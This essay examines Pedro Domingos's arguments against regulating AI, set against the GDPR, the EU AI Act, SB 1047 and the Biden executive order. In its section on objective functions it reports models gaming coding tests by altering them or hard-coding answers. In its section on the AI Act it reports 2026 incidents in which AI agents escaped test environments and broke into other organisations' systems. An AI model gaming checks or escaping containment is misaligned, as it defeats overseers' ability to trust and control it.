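# Pedro Domingos's opposition to AI regulation: the EU AI Act, California's SB 1047 and the Biden executive order

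## Why does Pedro Domingos think AI should not be regulated?

Pedro Domingos is a Portuguese computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Washington who opposes the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). He accepts rules for particular uses of AI but rejects rules on the technology itself. He thinks that only making AI more intelligent would make it safer, and that such rules slow this down. He has argued this mostly in interviews, in English and Portuguese, since 2021.

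Domingos's research combines logic and probability. He became known for Markov logic networks, according to Fidias EU Parliament's *Why Europe is losing the AI Battle* (2024), a podcast episode on European AI law. In these networks each logical rule has a weight, and a state of the world that breaks a rule becomes less probable rather than impossible. His popular book *The Master Algorithm* (2015) sorted AI researchers into five "tribes", who work with symbols, neural networks, evolution, Bayesian statistics and analogy, and argued that human-level AI will need to combine their approaches. His latest attempt to combine them is Tensor Logic, a programming language he presented in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Pedro Domingos* (2025). He has also written a satirical novel, *2040*, in which a chatbot runs for president of the United States. He told Torrao (2026), in *Diella e Grok, os “chatbots”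 que chegaram ao topo da política*, that the plot is a fight over who controls the machine, and that the chief executive at its centre comes to think the people should share that control.

The rules in dispute are European and American. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, governs the use of personal data. Part of the argument over it concerns a right to explanation, meaning a person's right to learn how an automated decision about them was made. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties by level of risk, with strict ones for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or credit. It also has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October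 2023 assigned AI-related tasks to federal agencies and required developers of the largest models to report to the government.

### Uses of AI, and AI itself

Domingos's main distinction is between regulating AI itself and regulating its applications. In a 2023 television debate that the Rotman School of Management later printed, he said governments can and should regulate cars, planes, nuclear plants and specific applications of AI, but that regulating AI as such is like regulating quantum mechanics or mechanical engineering. He argued that rules written in advance are almost bound to be wrong because nobody has yet seen what he would call a real AI. He also wanted as many people as possible to have the technology because, in his view, the more complex a system is, the more people need to look for its bugs.

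In the same debate, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, said she shared his wish for the benefits but pointed out that medical research produces its results within a system of trials and approvals. Domingos replied that drug approval is a poor model because it causes deaths. Hadfield then noted that governments took about fifty years to develop rules for cars, and doubted that anyone has that long with a technology that can change whole markets at once. She proposed a modest start with a national registry, in which developers would confidentially tell the government what models exist and how they were trained.

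Domingos accepts in principle rules on how AI is used, but not rules on the technology itself. Most of the AI Act sorts systems by use, so it is the kind of rule he allows, whatever he thinks of the execution. SB 1047 and the reporting duty in the Biden order covered models before anyone had put them to use, and selected them partly by a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies. His objection in principle therefore applies much more strongly to the American measures than to most of the AI Act, even though he has aimed most of his scorn at Europe.

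He has also proposed an alternative to conventional rules. In *The Hype, the Hope, and the Practical Realities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, he said the government has "a very important role" in monitoring technology companies. He argued that AI moves too fast for even a thousand-page bill. Society should instead decide on constraints that AI systems' goals must satisfy, and the government should run its own AIs to police the others, as already happens in finance. He repeated the proposal for government AIs in the 2023 debate, and Hadfield agreed with it. Binding constraints enforced by the government still seem to be a form of regulation.

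The bluntest statement attached to Domingos's name is therefore a bit misleading. *AI should NOT be regulated at all!* (2024) is Machine Learning Street Talk's headline for a podcast episode of 25 August 2024, which runs over two hours and spends about six minutes on regulation, starting at 1:29:12. In the programme's weaker summary of his position, he is sceptical of current regulatory efforts, thinks they are misguided, and wants faster development. A person can believe all of that and still want different rules, as Domingos apparently did in 2021.

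### Stupidity as the danger

Domingos gave his longest statement of the general case against regulation in September 2023, in a conversation with José Maria Pimentel, host of the Portuguese podcast 45 Graus. He said the danger shown in films, of a machine turning evil of its own accord, is imaginary. The real dangers, he said, are people who use AI for bad ends and systems that do harm because they don't understand what they are supposed to do. He argued that the second kind of harm happens every day and comes from too little intelligence, so limiting AI's intelligence is the exact opposite of a solution. He made the same point in the Rotman debate, saying, "Stupid AI is unsafe AI."

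*Pedro Domingos*, Calum Chace's write-up of another 2023 interview, illustrates the argument with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 was trained on the entire web, so people thought it was as clever as a person who had read all of it. Domingos thought it was stupid, and wanted it to be smarter so that it would make good decisions about who gets a loan or who goes to jail.

This seems right for plain errors. A face-recognition system that fails on dark faces, one of his examples to Pimentel, was trained on too few of them and handles low contrast badly, and better data and better models do fix that. But the argument mostly leaves open what to do in the meantime. If a system is too stupid to decide who goes to jail, a government can forbid courts to use it while developers build a smarter one. A rule that makes developers show that a system works before it decides anything important would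 address the fault Domingos complains of. He would have to show that such a rule does more harm by slowing improvement than good by preventing bad decisions, and that depends on the rule.

Malicious use is a harder problem for Domingos to answer, because a more intelligent tool is also more useful to a criminal. Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, argued in the Rotman debate that the damage one bad actor can do grows with the power of the system. Domingos's answer, as Chace reports it, is that criminals will improve their AI anyway, and holding back everyone else would be like freezing the design of police cars while getaway cars get faster. This is a decent argument against a general pause, which is what he was answering at the time, but a weaker one against rules on who gets access to what. In a 2024 interview with the news agency Lusa, which Notícias ao Minuto published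 as *The most important thing is to "be critical consumers of information"*, he said the danger lies in whoever holds the machine gun and not in the gun, but most countries regulate machine guns for that reason.

### Control through the objective function

Domingos's argument from machine learning concerns the objective function, the mathematical measure of success that training increases. People write a function J(θ) that scores how well a system does with a given set of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and training searches for the θ that makes J as large as possible. More intelligence improves the search but does not change J. Domingos concludes that intelligence and control are separate, and that even an infinitely intelligent system would stay under control through its objective.

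Domingos uses several analogies to argue that people can control AI. In the Rotman debate, he compared an AI's objective function to a car's steering wheel, which a driver can use without understanding the engine. He told ITIF that DNA controls the animals it builds, although it has no understanding of them and they are all far smarter than it is. He told Pimentel that people bred wolves into dogs and don't lie awake wondering if their dogs will kill them, so they shouldn't fear a machine bred much more thoroughly to serve.

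The biological comparisons are not very comforting. One topic in London Futurists' *Against pausing AI research*, the interview Chace wrote up, was that humans pursue goals contrary to their genetic drives. For example, evolution "trained" people to reproduce, but they invented contraception. Pimentel observed that dogs sometimes attack their owners, which Domingos attributed to malfunction. A few minutes earlier, Domingos had called it physically and mathematically impossible for a properly designed machine to turn bad on its own. When pressed on whether he meant impossible or very unlikely, he settled for very unlikely, since programs have bugs and stray radiation can flip a bit. He compared this to a coffee mug leaping off the table, which he said the laws of physics allow but nobody plans for.

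A more serious worry than bugs or radiation is a machine that works perfectly but pursues a slightly wrong objective. The London Futurists hosts put this to Domingos as the King Midas problem. The objective people write down, J, is nearly always a stand-in for something they can't specify. Since 2025, AI developers and outside testers have repeatedly reported this gap between the written objective and the intended one in models trained by trial and error on a score. Given a broken program and a set of tests it must pass, a model will sometimes raise its score without fixing the program, either by altering the tests or by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

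Domingos can fairly say that these models never left their objective, since they did what J rewarded. But his argument requires control over the outcome, which control over J does not guarantee. A lack of intelligence does not fully explain these failures either. In some of the reported cases, the model correctly described what the user wanted in its written reasoning, then took the shortcut. More capable models also find loopholes that weaker ones miss, so extra intelligence can make this problem worse until somebody repairs the objective. These cases refute the idea that writing the objective is enough to control the outcome, though none of them amounts to a machine seizing power.

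Harris raised a related difficulty. Keeping its options open helps a system reach whatever goal it has, he said, so capable systems have a reason to seek power even if nobody put one into the objective. Domingos knows the argument and concedes part of it, that a system may form sub-goals people don't choose. His best reply is that people can still check the results. As he told Chace, "solving AI problems is exponentially hard, but checking the solutions is easy."

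The idea comes from complexity theory. Domingos describes AI as solving NP-complete problems. The best known general methods for solving these take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but checking a proposed answer is quick. For example, a puzzle with 50 yes-or-no choices has 2⁵⁰ possible answers, about 1.1 quadrillion. If the answer must satisfy 200 conditions, checking it only requires going through those 200 conditions. An answer that meets them all is correct, no matter how clever the solver was or what it was "thinking".

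Domingos is right that solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, and the point is underrated. Checking is also how people caught the models that cheated on their tests. But an NP-complete problem comes with a check that is complete by definition, while outside mathematics someone has to invent one. In the coding cases, the tests that the models cheated on were themselves the check. A lender finds out only years later whether a borrower repaid. For a cure for cancer, his favourite example of what AI will bring, checking means clinical trials, the slow approval process that he told Hadfield causes deaths. In medicine, he can't easily cite easy checking as a reason not to worry about control and also have fast approval of whatever the machine proposes.

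Domingos partly admits how much work it would take to keep AI systems in check. According to Chace, he has speculated that most people may one day work full-time checking that AI systems still follow their objectives.

Some of the researchers who worry most about controlling AI have also moved towards seeing it as a solvable engineering problem. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, had long warned that advanced systems might preserve themselves and deceive people. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his new research pointed to a technical solution and had raised his optimism "by a big margin". This somewhat supports Domingos's confidence that control is possible, but it gives less support to his claim that the objective function already provides it, since Bengio thought new research was necessary.

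### How small a risk is small enough?

Pimentel asked whether even a small risk matters if the possible loss is everything. Domingos agreed that the risk is not zero. He put the chance of "one of these things" happening at 0.001%, and said that others put it at 0.1% and still others at 10%. He gave no time limit, and it isn't entirely clear which events he was counting. If the event is human extinction and the population is 8 billion, the expected number of deaths is 80,000 at 0.001%, 8 million at 0.1% and 800 million at 10%. For comparison, cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year worldwide.

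| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | The same number in cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (Domingos) | 80,000 | about 3 days |
| 0.1% | 8 million | about 10 months |
| 10% | 800 million | about 80 years |

Domingos concluded that these dangers, even if real, are insignificant next to the benefits. That follows easily from his own estimate of the risk, which AI would outweigh by bringing forward a cure for cancer by a single week. At the 10% figure, AI would have to save 800 million lives to offset the risk, which is not absurd over a century but needs scrutiny.

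The calculation for regulation is slightly different, because hardly any of these laws offers a choice between AI and no AI. Suppose a rule cuts the probability of extinction by Δp and slows progress enough to cause D deaths that faster progress would have prevented. Counted in lives, the rule is worth having if Δp × 8 billion is greater than D. If the probability of extinction is 0.001%, even a rule that removes the risk altogether saves 80,000 expected lives, fewer than would be lost by delaying a cancer cure by a week. If the probability is 10%, a mediocre rule that reduces it to 9% saves 80 million expected lives, equal to eight years of cancer deaths. So two people can share all of Domingos's values and accept everything he says about the benefits, yet disagree about a safety law purely because one puts the risk at 0.001% and the other at 10%. Most of the disagreement comes from this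 ten-thousandfold difference in a probability that the argument takes as an input.

Domingos did not derive his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. It seems to rest on his belief that human-level AI is far away. He told Chace that it would take a hundred years "give or take an order of magnitude", or between ten and a thousand years, and that its arrival within ten was about as likely as his being struck by lightning. He made that judgement in 2023, about the systems of that year. In the Rotman debate he added that most AI researchers do not see an existential threat. Harris cited a poll in which 48% of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Both statements can be true, though only just, and even if the other 52% all agreed with Domingos, nearly half the field would put the chance at ten thousand times his figure or more. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Domingos described in that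 debate as a great researcher and "a bit other-worldly", was still calling for strict regulation in 2026. Black Belt News Network (2026) reported that he told a conference in Geneva that it remained unclear whether humanity could coexist with superintelligent AI.

Pimentel made a more basic objection, that the risks and benefits are not symmetrical. Extinction can't be undone, he said, whereas a longer life or a richer world is merely good. (The table favors Domingos here, because it counts only people now alive and not those who would have lived later.) Domingos granted that the fear is not absurd, but explained it by evolution. Our ancestors did well to run from a bush that might hide a lion, he said, because the best a day could offer them was food and a mate. But an ancestor too frightened to leave the cave starved, and today the possible gains are far larger than any that existed when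 the instinct evolved. He concluded that AI has both bigger downsides and bigger upsides, and that one has to count both.

This is a plausible account of why people overrate dangers, but it doesn't answer Pimentel's point that extinction is irreversible and would rule out all the later benefits. Domingos had given a better answer a little earlier, almost in passing, when he said that AI is much more likely to save humanity from extinction than to cause it. If that is true, holding AI back also risks an irreversible loss, and the asymmetry disappears. This requires AI to lower the chance of extinction from other causes, such as pandemics or asteroids, by more than it adds. If AI adds a risk of 0.001%, a reduction of just over one in 100,000 is enough. If it adds 10%, the other dangers would have to total more than 10%, and AI would have to remove most of that. Domingos didn't estimate how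 much AI would reduce the other dangers, so this claim, like the rest of his argument, depends on his small estimate of the risk from AI. Even if he is right, a rule that lowered the added risk without delaying the protection would still be a good rule.

### Postcodes, income and race

Domingos's argument about discrimination is separate from all this and, I think it fair to say of most readers, less familiar.

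One of Domingos's arguments concerns laws that stop a lender from using facts about an applicant that correlate with race. He gave Pimentel the example of a bank that wants to predict whether people will repay their loans.

If repayment depends on income, and race matters only because average incomes differ, then knowing an applicant's race doesn't improve the bank's prediction once it knows their income. A bank that can't see income predicts less accurately, which can hurt the people the law is meant to protect. In an invented example, people with high incomes repay 95% of the time and people with low incomes 80%. High earners make up 80% of group A and 40% of group B. The bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 90%. If it sees income, it lends to every high earner in both groups and to nobody else. If it can't see income but can guess the group, it relies on the group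 averages, which are 92% for A and 86% for B. It then lends to everyone in A and no one in B, so high earners in B are refused loans because of their race.

Domingos makes the same argument about postcodes. American law bars lenders from using them because of redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods to avoid lending to Black people. He thinks the ban makes the results more racist, because postcodes help predict whether borrowers will repay.

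Pimentel pointed out that the lawmakers wanted banks to use neither race nor the proxy. If the bank can't see income and can't guess the group either, every applicant looks like the overall average (89% if the groups are the same size) and nobody gets a loan, which is a bad result but not a racist one. So Domingos has shown that such bans make decisions less accurate, and that they backfire when race can be inferred from another variable, but not that they must increase discrimination.

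The argument also depends on what the banned variable measures. It is strongest for income and more doubtful for postcodes. If lenders avoided a district for decades, they may be partly responsible for its low house prices and missed payments, and a model that uses the postcode accurately will put new applicants at a disadvantage because of those earlier refusals. Domingos partly addresses this by proposing to train systems on whether people repaid. He warns that training them on loan officers' past decisions would copy the officers' prejudices. His approach removes the officers' opinions from the data, but their decisions still affect it, because a bank has repayment records only for the people it lent to.

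When Pimentel said that reality itself can carry social bias, Domingos agreed but called it a different problem. In his view, machine learning should give a correct picture of the world, and people should do the work of changing it, which they will do better with an accurate picture than a doctored one. He made a similar point to ITIF in 2021, saying that most papers on biased AI find a correlation with race or sex and jump to the conclusion that the system is biased. In the invented example, the bank that sees income still lends to 80% of group A and 40% of group B. Domingos does not consider this gap, which American lawyers call disparate impact, evidence of discrimination. A legislator may accept all his statistics and still decide that lenders should have to reduce a gap of that size, a question that cannot be settled by facts about machine learning.

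### His view since 2024

In the 2024 interview with Lusa, reported in Notícias ao Minuto's *Pedro Domingos*, he called the way governments regulate AI "completely wrong, particularly in Europe". He put his hopes in digital literacy, which he considers as necessary as reading and arithmetic. His remarks of January 2026 had a different emphasis but retracted none of this. When Torrao asked him about Albania's decision to appoint a chatbot as a minister, he thought it highly premature. He said people should verify everything an AI tells them, and a decision that involves AI should pass through many hands, including those of the people it affects. People should also understand enough about AI to demand control over the decisions that affect them through it.

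Domingos said that an AI belongs to a person or an organisation, and that the owner is responsible for what it does. This legal rule applies to whoever puts the system to use, and he had said in 2023 that regulation should apply there too. The rule doesn't address harm too large for any owner to pay for, which is the case SB 1047's supporters had in mind.

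## Did European law harm AI as he said it would?

Domingos made his clearest prediction about European law in a tweet in January 2018, four months before the GDPR took effect. He wrote that from 25 May the EU would require algorithms to explain their output, "making deep learning illegal". Deep learning is the method behind chatbots, image recognition and most other recent AI. A deep network computes its output using millions or billions of numerical weights learned in training, and nobody can tell from those weights why it produced a particular output. A law requiring such an explanation would therefore seem to rule out deep learning. Data Science Central's *GDPR and the Paradox of Interpretability* quoted the tweet about two months before the law took effect and asked whether it could be true.

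Four articles of the GDPR deal with automated decisions. Article 22, as the law firm Ropes & Gray summarises it, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to tell them that it makes such decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets them ask for that information. These rules cover decisions about people, such as refusing a loan or a job, and leave out much of what deep learning does. Synced's *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?*, a report on the tweet, gave the example of machine translation, where users care far more about the result than about how the program reached it.

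Lawyers disagreed about whether even a refused borrower could demand reasons. The GDPR mentions a right to explanation only once, in Recital 71, and recitals help interpret a law but don't create rights. KDnuggets' *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?* collected the opposing views. Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at Oxford, thought companies had to describe only how their systems work in general. She pointed out that the European Parliament had proposed a binding right to explanation that the final law left out. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that meaningful information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, whatever the law calls it. Casey (2018), in *The Next Chapter in the GDPR’s “Right to Explanation” Debate*, sided with them because the authorities that enforce the GDPR had by then read it that way. But he allowed that the GDPR might not require a complete explanation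 of each case.

Domingos's critics mostly attacked his conclusion about deep learning. Eric Topol, a cardiologist, replied that the rule would make human intelligence illegal too, since nobody can explain that either. Thomas Dinsmore, of the software company Cloudera, made a more useful objection. He wrote that a right to explanation had existed for years, and that a duty to explain decisions affects the system that issues them but not necessarily how data scientists train their models. Domingos had some support, though. On the day the law took effect, Fortune (2018) quoted the law professor Lilian Edwards as saying that people can't see how a machine-learning system reaches a decision because it doesn't follow written rules.

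Dinsmore's distinction works because a company can explain a decision without understanding the network. Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed doing this with counterfactuals, which tell people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have said yes at £45,000. The bank looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that changes the model's answer to "yes", which only requires running the model on altered inputs. If a higher income never hurts an application, nine runs will locate a threshold between £30,000 and £60,000 to within £100, whatever the model's size, because each run halves the range.

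The method has limits. A higher income, a smaller loan or a longer employment record might each have changed the bank's decision, and the bank chooses which to mention. Knowing that the threshold is £45,000 also doesn't tell an applicant whether that threshold is sensible.

### Accuracy and explanation

Domingos made a better argument in a blog post, quoted in Synced's *GDPR Explanation vs AI Performance?*, than in the tweet. He wrote that accuracy often comes at the expense of explainability. He would rather be diagnosed by an algorithm that is 90% accurate and gives no reasons than by one that is 80% accurate and gives them. Other people might choose differently, so he asked why the government should impose the same choice on everyone.

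On his numbers, the algorithm that gives no reasons misdiagnoses 100 patients in 1,000, and the one that gives reasons misdiagnoses 200. But one use of reasons is that a doctor can notice bad ones. If doctors catch more than half of the 200 mistakes, fewer than 100 remain. (This assumes that doctors never overrule a correct diagnosis, which favors the algorithm that gives reasons.) So Domingos is right to prefer the algorithm without reasons if doctors would catch fewer than half of the other one's errors. That seems plausible for a scan in which the algorithm already detects more than they do, and less plausible where the mistake is a wrong entry in the patient's record.

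His appeal to choice works well for patients, who want the right answer as much as their doctors do, but badly for people applying for loans or jobs. A loan applicant doesn't choose the bank's algorithm, and the bank cares less than the applicant does when it turns away a good borrower. The GDPR leaves some room for choice where people have it, since Article 22 permits fully automated decisions with a person's explicit consent.

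There is some evidence that explainability reduces accuracy. According to Data Science Central, American regulators had interpreted a similar duty in lending and insurance to mean that companies could use only the simplest models. Equifax, a credit-rating company, compared those models with deep learning on 72 months of its own data. It reported that deep learning improved accuracy by 15% and identified many declined loans that lenders could have made safely. But Equifax also developed a way to explain its deep networks, and apparently persuaded some regulators to accept it. The example therefore supports Domingos's case against a rule that allows only simple models much more than his case against one that allows any model a company can explain.

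### The ruling on Dun & Bradstreet

The EU's Court of Justice did not say what the GDPR requires until 2025, in case C-203/22. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, had pointed out that the court left the question open in an earlier case about credit scores. C-203/22 began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment.

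The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation, according to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

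Taken literally, Domingos's tweet was false. Deep learning stayed legal in Europe, and the EU now has a procedure for approving it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lists machine-learning and generative systems among the types that independent bodies can apply to assess. The closest thing to a ban came in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. Its main complaints were that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's data and didn't check users' ages. These complaints had little to do with whether a neural network can give reasons.

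The tweet is more accurate if read as hyperbole. Domingos was right that the EU would require explanations, at least for serious decisions that a machine makes alone, and on this he read the law more accurately than some of the people who corrected him. He was wrong that deep learning couldn't supply them, and Wachter, who had doubted that the right to an explanation existed, had already shown how it could. The Court's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual, which a company can compute for any network. It is still harder to describe the principles that a network with thousands of inputs "actually" applied than those of a scorecard with ten. A cautious lender might therefore choose the scorecard and lose accuracy, which is the kind of loss his blog post was about, but using the network would still be legal.

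The AI Act adds another right to explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, lets people ask whoever used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk areas. AlgoSoc notes that it matters only where the GDPR doesn't already give people an explanation. It probably adds most where a human makes the final decision, since the GDPR's rules concern decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it seems nobody can use it yet.

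### The AI Act so far

In a 2024 Lusa interview reported by Notícias ao Minuto, Domingos called Europe's approach "completely wrong" because, he said, Europe has a tradition of absurd regulations and looks at privacy in the wrong way. He argued that people should ask how to use their data for the greatest benefit to themselves and the causes they believe in. He thought the GDPR and the AI Act would instead make them keep it "under the mattress", like cash that earns no interest.

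This describes the GDPR better than the AI Act. Under the GDPR, a company must collect data for a stated purpose and keep no more than that purpose needs, but people who work in machine learning often find a use for data only after they have it. Still, the GDPR also lets people move their data from one company to another, which they would need to do to invest it. The AI Act mostly regulates what systems do. Its 2026 amendment widened the permission to process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, where a company strictly needs it to find and correct bias. Domingos should approve of that, since he thinks lenders discriminate more when they can't see the relevant facts.

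Domingos hoped for digital literacy, so he should also have liked one of the Act's first duties. From February 2025, the Act required companies to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The amendment only requires companies to support staff in learning about AI, because lawmakers decided the original duty burdened small firms too much.

His other contribution to the debate on European AI law was the episode *Why Europe is losing the AI Battle*, which Fidias EU Parliament released on 11 February 2024. The AI Act did not enter into force until 1 August. If Europe was already losing in February, the Act could have contributed only through companies' expectations of it.

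The Act applies in stages, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out in detail.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and the duty on staff literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and most transparency rules |
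| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI for making child abuse material or intimate images without consent, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The high-risk duties would have begun in August 2026 and August 2027, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. In its preamble, lawmakers admitted to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", which they blamed on technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time. Domingos can fairly count this admission as a concession, although it concerns the EU's own lateness more than any mistake about AI. The law firm White & Case advised companies in *EU AI Omnibus enters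 into force, amending the AI Act* that they have more time to comply but nearly as much work to do.

Domingos also argues that rules written in advance are almost bound to be wrong, and the history of the Act gives this some support. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its draft in April 2021. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's main drafter, said in an interview summarised in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* that ChatGPT appeared when the Council, which represents the member states, was a week from finishing its own version. Lawmakers then added a section on general-purpose models under what he called "enormous time pressure". They also failed to foresee apps that undress people in photographs, which led to the ban of December 2026. But the EU passed the whole amendment in about nine months, so it can correct at least some of its mistakes fairly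 quickly.

The Act's rules on general-purpose models have the most force today and come closest to regulating AI itself. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first to face these powers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies escaped their test environments. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's got into the systems of three other organisations. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

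OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, cited in Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and it could open formal investigations that month or in January (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether it can, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. A narrow reading of the exemption would bring much more laboratory work under the Act, which matters for Domingos's argument about slower progress.

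### Did the rules cause Europe's lag?

Nobody can yet measure the full effect of duties that begin in 2027 and 2028. The Commission reviewed the Act in May 2026 and found it too early to assess even the bans, which had applied for over a year. But companies can react to a law before it applies. Silicon Continent describes an American entrepreneur who said he would stay out of Europe because his program, which adapts lessons to each child, would soon be illegal there. The Act classes such a program as high-risk, which requires risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and an assessment before sale. It bans only one possible feature, inferring pupils' emotions. Like Domingos in his tweet, the entrepreneur mistook a burden for a ban, and if enough founders do the same, Europeans will lose products that the Act allows.

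Economists have had time to measure the GDPR's effects, and their results are the best evidence Domingos has. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) found that venture funding for European technology firms fell by a double-digit percentage relative to funding for American ones after the law took effect. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and that the rate of new apps fell by half. Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) used records from a cloud-computing company and found that European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms, as if the law had made data 20% more expensive. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, has cited the 20% figure in calling for reform. These studies don't measure what people gained in privacy, but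 the economic harm looks real.

The GDPR has also delayed products. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, two months after most of the world, because the Irish regulator had questions about privacy. Meta's assistant came in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch, following a dispute over training on Facebook and Instagram posts. Apple also held back its AI features, but it blamed a European competition law that Domingos wasn't talking about. Europeans eventually got these products, though waiting months for them was annoying and sometimes expensive.

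Mazzini's criticism of the AI Act carries some weight because he wrote much of it. He told Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, that the European model has become "too complex, too broad and too rigid". He would have started sector by sector, with a few clearly defined high-risk uses and real exemptions for small companies, which struggle most with the burden. This is close to Domingos's distinction between AI and its uses. In September 2025 Mazzini told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that he doubted whether AI technology should be regulated at all, though he told Spence that he still believed in the value of regulating AI. His complaints are an expert's judgement of the law's design, and we can't use them to measure how much innovation it has prevented.

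On the other side, *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that Europe's weakness is older than these laws. In 2003 Europe accounted for 22% of the world's spending on high-tech research and development, against 55% for the United States. By 2013, five years before the GDPR took effect, Europe's share had fallen to 18%. Europe had put its money into industries such as cars. The article also points to expensive electricity and scarce finance, and to China, whose best models were by one estimate only two months behind America's despite strict and frequently changing rules. The comparison with China is weaker than it looks, since many of the Chinese rules control what chatbots may say, and a country can succeed despite bad rules. But it counts against the idea that heavy regulation is enough to stop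 a country from competing.

Bruegel's figures explain why Europe was behind in the first place, while the studies of the GDPR measure what changed after 2018, so both can be right. The size of the gap suggests that regulation is the smaller factor. From 2013 to 2024, private investment in AI came to $471 billion in the United States, more than nine times the EU's total of about $50 billion. An assumption generous to Domingos would be that European regulation cut the EU's figure by a quarter in every one of those years, including the five before the GDPR applied. Even then, the EU would have attracted about $67 billion without that regulation, and the United States would still have invested seven times as much.

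## What happened to SB 1047 and the Biden executive order?

The American measures are a weaker test of Domingos's views than the European laws. SB 1047 never took effect because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and President Trump revoked the Biden order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

Domingos doesn't seem to have commented publicly on either. Machine Learning Street Talk released its interview with him three days before the California Assembly voted on SB 1047, but the programme's notes don't mention any law. Eye on AI (2024) released a conversation with him about AI governance the day after the veto. He may have mentioned the bill in passing in one of these interviews, but no such remark has surfaced, and neither has any about California's later law or Trump's AI policy. His name is also not among the 228 signatures on *Open Letter*, a petition asking Newsom to veto the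 bill. The people who fought these measures may have had different reasons from his, so we can use the record to test only his general claim that rules on AI itself slow progress and do harm.

### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to stop people from using AI for disasters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024), published before the vote. The final version covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) and more than $100 million of computing. Someone who modified a covered model became responsible for the new version only after spending more than $10 million on the changes.

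For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $139 million and the bill applies. If the price falls to $1, the same run costs about $69 million and the bill doesn't apply. The cost test therefore largely dealt with a common objection to compute thresholds, which is that a rule written for large companies eventually covers small ones as computing gets cheaper.

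SB 1047 would have required developers to secure a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan before training it. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers.

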